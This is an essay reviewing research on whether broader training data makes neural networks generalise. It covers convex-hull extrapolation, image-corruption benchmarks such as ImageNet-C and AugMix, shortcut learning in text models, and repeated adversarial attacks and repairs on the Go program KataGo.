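There is a geometric argument that networks must already do more than fill gaps between examples. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) calls a prediction interpolation if the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation if it lies outside.

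In high dimensions, nearly every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. A new photograph is outside the hull if some weighted combination of its pixel values is more extreme than in every training photograph. With thousands of pixels, there are so many combinations that almost any photograph is more extreme in at least one. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, enclosing most new points takes about 2^(d/2)/d examples. For 100 dimensions that is 11 trillion, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made the point that high-dimensional volume gathers near the boundary. In a ball of 100 dimensions, over 99 per cent of the volume lies in the outer twentieth of the radius.

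Balestriero and colleagues found much the same inside a trained network, which turns each photograph into 512 numbers. They picked some of those numbers at random and checked how many ImageNet test photographs fell within the hull of about a million training photographs. With 10 numbers, 90 per cent of the test photographs fell within it, but with 20 only 26 per cent did, and with 30 only 1 per cent.

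The networks classify such photographs well, so lying outside the hull cannot be what makes an input hard, and a network can work without training data that surrounds every input it will meet. This removes one bad argument against rule-finding, but it gives little support to the claim that networks find rules. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones, so they were new pictures of familiar kinds even though they lay outside the hull. A camel on grass may be no further outside the hull than another camel in the desert, and the average of two photographs lies inside the hull even though no ordinary camera would produce it.

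Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the hull was drawn in the wrong space. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers to eight, or even four, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most test pictures lay inside the hull in that compressed space. But he also gives the hull little weight, because a picture's closeness to the training data better predicted whether the network would classify it correctly, especially in more accurate networks. His experiments used handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and did not test new kinds of failure. If closeness matters most, broad data can help by supplying nearer neighbours, which fits absorption, or by changing which inputs the network represents as near, which is closer to rule-finding.

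*Broadening the training set for alignment*, in which Seth Herd proposes widening the range of decisions used in alignment training, gives an example of the kind of closeness people usually have in mind. A network trained on forks with three and five tines may never have seen one with four, but that fork lies between known cases. A fork with six tines lies outside the known cases in its number of tines but among them in every other respect, and the difference hardly shows in pixel geometry.

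### New rules rather than more examples

People who favor broad training data have had to decide what should be broad when training AI agents, which act and respond to results. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, share Amodei's expectation. They think today's reinforcement learning produces brittle skills because it uses narrow tasks, as language models did before GPT-3, and that scaling up reinforcement learning will produce general skills. Their company, Mechanize, has a business interest in training environments.

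A position paper by Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, is more specific about what to scale. Zhang and colleagues define an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run: which actions are possible, what each one does, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. If an agent is learning to use an online shop, its developers can record more purchases or set it new goals, such as returning a parcel, without changing how the shop works. They can also build shops where the buttons, the search function or the error messages work differently. Zhang and colleagues argue that only such changes to the rules train an agent to work out an unfamiliar system by trying things. They don't count a rewrite of the shop's code as a rule change if the agent could never notice the difference.

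The paper's argument is about averages. Adding tasks raises an agent's average performance in one environment, while adding environments raises its average over a whole distribution of them. The paper is clearly right that improving one average need not improve the other, but it reports no new experiments, and the distribution of environments is also limited. An agent trained on a thousand shops might learn how to explore any software, or it might learn only how to use those shops.

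Zhang and colleagues largely agree that if an agent will always work under stable rules, training it on more tasks within those rules may be enough. They also accept that careful human design is often the fastest way to a good environment, and they discuss the worry that agents will learn quirks of artificial worlds. Their claim covers abilities that include adapting when the rules change.

### One class of failure at a time

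The failure-class claim requires less of the network. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes an AI agent that identifies a class of situation in which a driving network keeps failing, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic, and supplies many variations of it for training. Within a class, this relies on rule-finding. If the road, the light and the colour of the leathers all vary, the examples have only the person on the ground in common. Across classes, it relies on absorption, since the agent still has to discover each class, and there must be few enough classes to cover them all.

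The network may still learn to rely on some other feature that the pictures share, as with the fire engines and their red paint. If every fallen motorcyclist in the pictures appears beside a motorcycle, the network may learn to brake for motorcycles lying on their side but not for a rider who has slid away from the bike.

### What each claim predicts

Suppose engineers add many varied pictures of fallen motorcyclists, spilled cargo and overturned lorries to a driving network's training data. They then test the network on fallen motorcyclists on mountain roads, a combination the new pictures did not include, and on a loose horse, a kind of edge case they kept out of training altogether.

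| Claim | Fallen motorcyclist on a mountain road | Loose horse |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Gain only if the added pictures come close | No gain |
| Failure classes | Gain | No gain |
| Rule-finding | Gain | Gain |

If the network does no better with the horse, that is evidence against rule-finding, at least for this data and this network, but not against absorption, whose supporters would respond by collecting pictures of horses. If it does better, absorption does not fully explain the gain, provided that the horse does not resemble something in the new pictures and that the network has not become more accurate at everything.

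The engineers have to define their classes before they run the test. If they define the class as "fallen motorcyclists", better performance on the horse is evidence for rule-finding. But if they widen the class afterwards to "things lying or standing in the road", the same improvement fits the failure-class claim equally well.

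## Does training on one kind of failure help with other kinds?

Researchers have used distorted photographs many times to test whether training on one kind of failure helps with others. A computer can add fog or grain to any picture, so it is easy to train a network on some distortions and save others for testing.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on one kind of image distortion and tested them on others. Two of the distortions were salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people. A network trained on uniform noise recognised objects under it better than people did, but on salt-and-pepper noise it scored close to chance (6.25 per cent, with 16 kinds of object to choose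 from). A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did about as badly on uniform noise.

Training on more distortions at once did not make networks reliable on a distortion they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion in the set except uniform noise, and another on all but salt-and-pepper noise. Each network learned its eight distortions well but scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the missing one. A network trained only on the missing noise scored above 70 per cent. Across the other distortions, training on one sometimes slightly improved performance on another and sometimes reduced it.

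One likely reason is that the two kinds of noise have to be removed in different ways. A network can handle salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring pure black and white pixels and using their neighbours instead. Uniform noise leaves no clean neighbours, so the network has to average over an area.

People did better than networks trained on clean photographs on most of the distortions, even though they viewed each picture for only a fifth of a second and had probably never seen some of the distortions before. So it is possible to do well on unfamiliar distortions. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that data augmentation alone may not be enough. But they applied only one type of distortion to each training picture, and later methods that mixed several did better.

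### ImageNet-C, AugMix and DeepAugment

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this kind of experiment into a standard test called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 distortions, which they call corruptions, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. Some are kinds of noise or blur, some imitate weather such as snow and fog, and the rest are mostly digital faults such as pixelation. For each corruption, the score is

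corruption error = 100 × (the network's error rates, summed over the five strengths) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed in the same way)

Corruption error is a network's error rate on one type of corruption, as a percentage of the error rate of AlexNet, an early image network. The comparison is needed because some corruptions hide more of the picture than others. If a network gets 60 per cent of foggy pictures wrong and AlexNet gets 80 per cent wrong, the network's corruption error for fog is 75. The overall score is the average over all 15 corruptions.

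Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, so each one tests a network on a kind of failure it has not seen in training. Earlier work by other researchers gave them reason to worry about such training. In that work, training on one type of blur did not protect a network against other types, and training on several could slightly lower its performance.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) described in *AugMix* a form of augmentation that did help with other kinds of failure. AugMix puts a training picture through a random chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing the number of shades. It does this three times, blends the three results in random proportions, and blends the outcome with the original picture. The training loss also penalizes the network for giving different predictions for the original and two such blends. The operations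 exclude any that overlap with ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast and brightness.

On a version of the test with tiny photographs, AugMix cut one network's error from 26.9 to 11.2 per cent and reduced error on all 15 corruptions. Applying a single random chain to each picture lowered the error to 17.0 per cent, adding blending lowered it to 13.1, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2. On ImageNet-C itself, the overall score fell from 80.6 to 68.4, and the network also made slightly fewer mistakes on clean photographs.

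Hendrycks and colleagues attribute much of the gain to variety, and their tests partly support this. On the tiny photographs, random chains of operations did better than AutoAugment, which uses the same operations in combinations tuned by a search (17.0 against 23.9 per cent error). On ImageNet-C, however, the tuned combinations did better than the random ones (72.7 against 76.1, where lower is better). Evidently the choice of operations matters as well as how much they vary.

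DeepAugment, described in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), produces stranger pictures by passing photographs through randomly damaged networks. The networks were built to compress or sharpen images, and the damage includes setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign. The photographs come out distorted but recognisable. Training on these pictures together with AugMix raised a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 percentage points, more than another network gained from pretraining on a thousand times as many labelled pictures.

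The same work tested whether the benefit extends beyond artificial corruptions. One test set consists of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The two methods together cut the error on these from 63.9 to 53.2 per cent, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same objects stayed at about 8 per cent. The improvement is therefore effective robustness rather than a by-product of better general accuracy. The error on real blurry photographs also fell.

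Training on altered pictures did little to help networks recognise shopfronts in a new country. A network trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 27 per cent of new ones from the same countries and 57 per cent of French ones. Adding pictures altered by DeepAugment raised the French figure to 59 per cent, and AugMix lowered it only to 55. On photographs of clothing taken from new angles or distances, networks improved no more than their accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the altered pictures mainly stop networks relying on texture. This helps with paintings and blurred photographs, which have unusual textures, but French shopfronts differ in their architecture. Jeon and colleagues found a similar limit in 2025 when they moved from artificial shifts to real-world datasets.

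### Measuring the distance between training and test

Training pictures can still show the effects of an operation that was left off the list of training operations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, noticed that AugMix can blend several slightly shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks like motion blur. They trained networks on different operations and tested them on motion blur. Training with shifts and other geometric operations reduced the error a good deal, but training with colour changes did not.

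To study this more generally, they needed a way to measure how alike two alterations are. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used the numbers in its last hidden layer, g(x), as a description of each picture x. An alteration t changes those numbers, and its average effect is

f(t) = the average, over pictures x, of g(t(x)) − g(x)

Two alterations are similar if their average effects are close together. This ignores whether they work by similar methods or change the same pixels.

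A method such as AugMix produces a wide range of alterations, so Mintun and colleagues also had to decide how to measure its distance from a corruption. They drew 100,000 alterations from the method and used the nearest one:

minimal sample distance = the smallest, over sampled alterations a, of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

where c runs over random versions of the corruption. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one method produces alterations at distances 1, 20 and 30 from fog, and another at 8, 9 and 10. The first is much further away on average, but its minimal sample distance is only 1, so it should protect better against fog.

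To justify using the minimum, they trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero, so a small fraction of close examples was enough.

In the main test, Mintun and colleagues trained a network for each of the 2^9 = 512 possible subsets of nine simple operations. They then ranked the subsets by minimal sample distance and by error, and compared the two rankings. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Brightness was one of the exceptions, perhaps because it already varies so much between photographs.

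If training on augmented images helps on ImageNet-C because the augmentations resemble its corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that resemble them less. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinary network had about the same error as on ImageNet-C (58 per cent). They fixed this procedure before seeing how the augmentation methods performed. The table shows how many percentage points each method took off the ordinary network's error. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of the image.

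| Method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. Five networks that did not get their robustness mainly from augmentation showed no consistent decline on the dissimilar corruptions, so those corruptions were not simply harder. The DeepAugment figures are less exact because those networks were trained with different settings.

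The gains also vary widely by corruption. DeepAugment with AugMix cut error by 31 points on one of the new noises, but by only about 2 on a corruption called inverse sparkles. Nearly all of the gains from AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian came from two of the ten corruptions. On the other eight, both methods average within a fifth of a point of the ordinary network, while AugMix is still about three points better.

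The distance measure wrongly placed one of the two, a noise with scattered dark pixels, far from ImageNet-C. I call this wrong because the noise is much like impulse noise, which scatters bright pixels, and every method helped with the dark-pixel noise. Distance also doesn't explain why training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks lost two-thirds of its benefit, since those pictures resemble none of the corruptions in either set.

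Even so, these results count against the strict patching view, because the best method reduced error by nine points on corruptions chosen for being unlike the usual ones. But these corruptions are all filters applied to a photograph, and none changes the objects in it, as a shift to French shopfronts does.

### Dropping a shortcut without learning the rule

Researchers can test this question more exactly with text, because they can choose the intended rule and how hard it is to learn. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained small networks to answer yes or no to sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was to say yes whenever the number 2 appeared. The intended rule was sometimes easy, such as "the sequence contains a 1", and sometimes hard, such as "two neighbouring numbers are equal".

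The shortcut and the rule agreed on all of the first 200,000 training examples. Jha and colleagues then added counterexamples, where the two disagreed. Some contained a 2 but broke the rule, so the right answer was no. Others followed the rule but contained no 2, so the right answer was yes. The researchers varied the number of each type from 0 to 100,000.

The number of counterexamples needed depended on how easily the network could extract the intended feature from its input. The measure of this was the number of bits needed to encode the right answers with the help of a network that is learning the feature, which was about 280 for the easy rule and about 250,000 for the hardest. For the easy rule, one counterexample containing a 2 for every 10,000 ordinary examples with a 2 was enough for the network to use the rule. For the hardest rule, even one for every ordinary example with a 2 was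 not enough. The network stopped relying on the 2, but it did not reliably use the rule unless it also had a great many counterexamples of the other type.

Adding a small number of examples of one kind could make the network worse on another. When Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 examples that satisfied the rule without a 2, the network got more of these right but began labelling sequences with neither feature "yes". It had apparently replaced the shortcut "no 2 means no" with something closer to "no 2 means yes". Accuracy rose on every type of sequence only when they added more examples. An engineer who tested only on the new type would have seen steady improvement from the start and missed the new errors.

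Engineers usually add the type of counterexample that is easier to write. For example, a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another might output "yes" whenever the two share most of their words. A template can produce thousands of pairs like "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Pairs in which the second sentence follows but shares few words with the first are much harder to produce, and people usually have to write them. In the number experiments, adding counterexamples of the easy type greatly improved accuracy on other counterexamples of that type, but had no clear effect on examples that satisfied the rule but not the shortcut.

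These were small networks with no pretraining, so the hard rules may have been harder for them than for a language model. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, extended the idea to pretrained models, proposing that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature after pretraining and on how much evidence the later training gives for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar bias toward more easily extracted features when the later training uses rewards. If this is right, the same thousand counterexamples could teach one model the intended rule and another only a different shortcut, depending on what each had learned before.

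### Edited sentences

Another way to discourage shortcuts is to have people edit existing examples just enough to change the right answer, then train on both versions. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. For example, a picture caption says that two children are eating a pizza, and a second sentence, "the two children are eating something", follows from it. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, which then contradicts the caption.

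Earlier results had been mixed. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) cites one experiment in which such data did not improve performance on new collections of sentence pairs. In another, on question answering, the data was worth having only if editing an example cost much less than creating a new one, and a third group found that the two cost about the same.

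Joshi and He's explanation is that the words nobody edited appear in both versions of a pair, once with each answer, so across the pairs they don't help predict the answer. The method is meant to make misleading cues uninformative in this way, but it does the same to words that matter. If workers always change the verb, the number "two" looks as irrelevant as any other unedited word, and the network may not learn that "three children" would also be wrong. Joshi and He proved for a simple linear model that such incomplete edits can be worse than none if the edited features carry too little of the information about the answer.

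They then sorted real edits by type and trained the language model RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples per type. The table shows its percentage accuracy on three types of edit.

| Training examples | Inserted words | Swapped words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Word swaps | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4 | 77.1 | 66.8 |

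Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. Training on replaced phrases helped more with other types of change, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that includes many changes of those types. In a second task, yes-or-no questions about a passage, swapping words in 683 of about 9,400 training examples also helped with other types of change, raising accuracy on edited quantities from 61 to 71 per cent and on insertions from 57 to 67.

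Joshi and He also found that variety helped. When they kept the number of examples at 1,400 but included more types of edit, the model did better on a separate collection of sentence pairs. Adding more edited data of the same sort was less useful. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary sentence pairs gave better results on that collection than edited ones, presumably because workers kept making the same few kinds of edit while new sentences brought new features. The edited data lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, the stronger of two pretrained models, from 73.8 to 70.0 per cent. It raised the accuracy of BERT, an older model, from 59.7 to 60.2 per cent, which is within the noise.

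Joshi and He suggest having a language model write the edits and people label them. This could make the edits more varied, but only if the model repeats itself less than the workers do.

### Gains in one place, losses in another

The same edited data strengthened an existing shortcut, which was to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. Workers often turned a true sentence into a false one by adding "not", so sentences with negation words became even more likely to be contradictions. On test sentences that contained such a word but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent. On a set of artificial sentences with an irrelevant negation added at the end, it fell from 58 to 50 per cent.

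Balancing the data so that "not" appears equally often with each answer does not make a network disregard the word. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found that some misleading features remain easy to recover from a network's internal numbers after balancing, because they combine with other words to determine the answer. A network that ignored "not", for example, would misread many sentences, so it needs to learn when the word matters.

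Some other kinds of added data reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Developers of language software sometimes write short tests for abilities such as handling negation or working out who a pronoun refers to, and train models on them. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) found that this training made models worse in general and carried over poorly to abilities left out of training. Mixing the tests with ordinary examples reduced the general harm, and more elaborate training methods could improve the transfer.

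Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared several changes to the training data for the sentence-pair task. Adding a second collection of sentence pairs raised average accuracy on unfamiliar test sets from 61.7 to 63.3 per cent but lowered accuracy on the original kind of sentence from 89.6 to 87.8. Within that average, accuracy rose by about five points on two tests of the shared-words shortcut and fell by about one on sentences with distracting phrases or noise. Removing the easiest 90 per cent of the original training data raised the average further, to 65.8, but cut accuracy on the original kind of sentence to 62.6. In question answering, a similar filter made results worse on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

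Images have similar cases. On tiny photographs, Patch Gaussian cut the error from 43 to 9 per cent when the noise was scattered dark pixels, but raised it from 43 to 60 per cent when the pictures had coloured fringes like those from a poor lens. On average across all ten dissimilar corruptions, the method still looks mildly helpful.

### What predicts transfer

These experiments fit the failure-class claim better than either the patching view or confident versions of rule-finding. Added examples often help with other failures of the same class, but the classes are not always the ones people would expect. Training on shifted copies of a picture helped with motion blur. In Mintun and colleagues' experiments, a corruption that imitates frosted glass behaved more like noise than like the other blurs, probably because it shuffles pixels. Training on uniform noise did not help with salt-and-pepper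 noise, or the reverse, although most people would group the two together.

For images, the distance between two alterations in a trained network's internal representations predicts fairly well whether training on one will help with the other. An engineer who has samples of a new alteration can use this distance to judge whether the current training data is likely to help. Like Ben-David and colleagues' bound, it requires samples, so it can't be used for unforeseen situations. The best preparation for those is probably a broad mixture of alterations. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many dissimilar alterations raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it, so a broad mixture does little harm and is more likely to include something similar to what the network will encounter.

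For text, the corresponding questions are whether the added examples vary the feature that will matter and how easily the model can extract that feature. Both are harder to measure in real tasks than in artificial ones, because nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a real task.

A network can score better on unfamiliar data by using a shortcut that happens to work there too, so better scores do not show that it has stopped relying on shortcuts. *Think Twice* (2023) found that question-answering models trained directly on data from outside the usual collection still relied on misleading features more than people do.

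Mintun and colleagues propose treating distortions as a learning problem in which each distortion is one example. AugMix learns from about ten operations, and ImageNet-C tests it on 15 corruptions. Few people would trust a classifier trained on ten pictures and tested on 15, especially if its designers had checked the same 15 after every change. Mintun and colleagues recommend using one set of corruptions for development and a second, dissimilar set for the final test.

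## What happens when an opponent searches for uncovered cases

Researchers who test networks on fog or noise choose the distortions in advance and don't change them after a repair. But an opponent can study the repaired network and look for cases the repair missed. The most thorough experiments with such opponents use the board game Go, where conditions favour the repair. The best programs beat every human player in ordinary games, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and amateurs can understand the weakness being repaired.

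### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading Go program with public code, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits mean more computation before each move.

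Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This opponent could use KataGo's network to predict replies to its moves. The opponent first learned to make KataGo, playing without search, pass too early and lose under the scoring rules. The researchers then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against such passes, and the opponent lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new opponent against the corrected program, which learned to exploit a different weakness.

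The new opponent builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The opponent then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. It usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the opponent captures the whole ring. The opponent won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72 per cent at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

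This opponent is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. People can also copy its strategy. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and used it to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network estimates whether a group is safe by passing information between neighbouring stones, and that this goes wrong when the stones form a loop. In a comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he reported that editing the position to break the loop often removes the error, even if other important features of the fight stay the same. He guesses that the network's simple method works in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. If so, KataGo's games against itself would almost never have included a position where it fails.

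### Adding rings to the training data

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, in a slightly different way.

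Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo, which they estimate needs only 64 visits to be superhuman. The December 2023 network had trained on rings for a year, yet it lost 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits to another retrained opponent. It also lost 91 per cent of games at 512 visits to an opponent whose trick involves no ring. KataGo gives away two stones in a place where it would then need to capture one back, which a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids.

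The developers added positions from both opponents to the training data in February 2024. By May, the first opponent's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the second's at 512 visits from 91 per cent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained one more opponent against the May network. It won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits by making KataGo form a larger, longer ring.

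The two-stone trick is the closest these experiments come to testing a kind of failure left out of training, and a year of training on rings did not prevent it. Ring training may still have helped a little, but nobody checked by training a similar opponent against an otherwise identical network without it. It probably did not create the weakness, because Wu found that older networks also misjudged such positions. He thinks the network generalises wrongly from ordinary games, where the same shape is fairly common and almost always harmless.

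### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether repeated repairs would eventually leave an opponent with nothing to exploit. They started with the June 2022 KataGo network, which had not been trained on rings. In each round, they trained the network until it stopped improving against the current opponent. It played 18 per cent of its training games against that opponent and the rest against itself. They then trained the opponent against the repaired network before starting the next round.

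After nine repairs, the network lost only a few per cent of games at moderate search to any opponent it had trained against. The researchers then trained the latest opponent once more, and that opponent won 59 per cent of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

They also trained a new opponent from an early starting point, before the original one had discovered rings, and gave it no access to the networks from the earlier rounds. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. It too captured rings, but these had loose links between the stones. Such links are normally safe, because a player whose link is cut on one side can connect on the other. The opponent threatened to cut a link, KataGo defended it, and the opponent captured the whole ring on its next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several exposed stones.

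Training this opponent took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the network. But that total includes KataGo's original training, most of which went into learning ordinary Go. The new opponent's training took about a third as much computation as the nine repairs and the eight rounds of attack between them.

Finding the attacks took by far the most computing, 5,114 days on one graphics processor over the whole experiment. Teaching the network to resist known attacks took 282 days. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if someone finds a way to produce varied ones with less computing.

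The final network was also weaker at ordinary Go than the network it had started from, which won 66 per cent of the games between them at 4,096 visits each. KataGo's developers used a much smaller share of special positions, partly to avoid weakening ordinary play.

### Changing the design of the network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board mainly through small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that this program reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A retrained opponent won 78 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Even the original opponent, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits.

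They conclude that self-play may be the cause and that convolution is not. Self-play gives a program little incentive to explore positions it already evaluates as settled. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a mixture of the two designs. They trained it and an ordinary convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' opponent, the mixed design lowered what they call the attack probability from 70 to 24 per cent. This shows that design can matter even without added edge cases. But the opponent already existed, and KataGo's repaired networks also did well against existing opponents.

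The win rates from Wang and colleagues and from Tseng and colleagues depend heavily on how much search the network used. The last column compares the opponent's total training computation, including any earlier training it built on, with the network's.

| Network | Opponent | Visits per move | Opponent's wins | Opponent's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
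| KataGo, June 2022 | Original | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine repairs | Latest in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
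| After nine repairs | Latest in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine repairs | New, with loose links | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine repairs | New, with loose links | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because it was trained only briefly, while its opponent started with all the training of the original opponent. The extra training needed to beat the transformer was less than the transformer's own training.

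### How much the repairs achieved

The repairs made attacks harder. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker needed more computation to raise its win rate against a repaired network than against an unrepaired one. The retrained opponent that beat the December 2023 network always built nearly the same shape inside the ring, which suggests that ring training had stopped many other shapes from working. KataGo also learned to resist that opponent faster than it had learned to resist the original.

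Deeper search also helped, but more against some opponents than others. After the nine repairs, increasing search from 512 to 4,096 visits nearly eliminated losses to the new opponent. But the May 2024 network still lost more than half of its games to the larger-ring attack, even at 65,536 visits.

Wu thinks it matters little which variant an opponent finds. Rings differ in size, in whether they enclose safe space of their own, in whether the group inside can survive, and in how many empty points lie next to each group, so there are too many combinations to list. Ordinary fights in Go also have too many variations to list, and some remain hard for professionals after a lifetime of study. KataGo's games against itself include plenty of ordinary fights, but what it learns from them does not carry over well enough to fights with rings. An opponent needs to find only one ring that KataGo misjudges,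 and then has little reason to look for others.

On this view, even a few tenths of a per cent of practice games is a small sample of a huge variety of positions, and the experiments are weak evidence of what far more ring training would do. But a person who knows to capture the group inside the ring can defend against nearly all the variants without practicing each one. KataGo trained on many positions where the game depended on this and still did not learn to do it reliably.

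This is worse than would be expected from the failure-class claim. Training on some rings helped with other rings, as expected, but not enough to withstand an opponent looking for exceptions. People may see rings as a single class when the network does not, as seems to be the case with salt-and-pepper and uniform noise.

It is unclear whether current KataGo networks have the same weakness. The project released new, stronger networks in March and April 2026, but its list of updates includes nothing about rings. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained opponent. In 2023 and 2024, researchers trained new opponents against several repaired networks and found a way to beat every one of those networks. The newer networks probably have exploitable gaps too, though it is unknown how hard they would be to find.

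A match in July 2026 is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength, but not about its resistance to rings. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He had said before the match that people cannot beat AI in an even game, according to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. In the deciding game, he concentrated on securing territory.

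### Why average and worst-case results diverge

Making a network's failures rarer improves its average performance, but its worst-case performance doesn't improve while an equally serious failure remains. Suppose a game-playing program misjudges one position in a thousand, and a repair corrects 99.9 per cent of those errors, so that it now misjudges one in a million. A player who reaches positions at random will meet an error a thousand times less often, but in the worst case the program still loses the game.

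The repair has also made the remaining failures harder to find. If a fraction ε of positions cause failures, an opponent testing positions at random needs 1/ε attempts on average, so in this example the average rises from a thousand attempts to a million. Real opponents need fewer attempts because they learn from positions that almost cause a failure. An opponent that spends months discovering a ring can then play it in every game.

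People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their experiments. Rings are probably only modestly more common in games against ordinary players than in training, so the limit on average loss, κ times the training loss, is still useful there. An opponent that forces a ring in every game can make κ so large that the limit is almost useless, even though KataGo's error rate in its own games is low.

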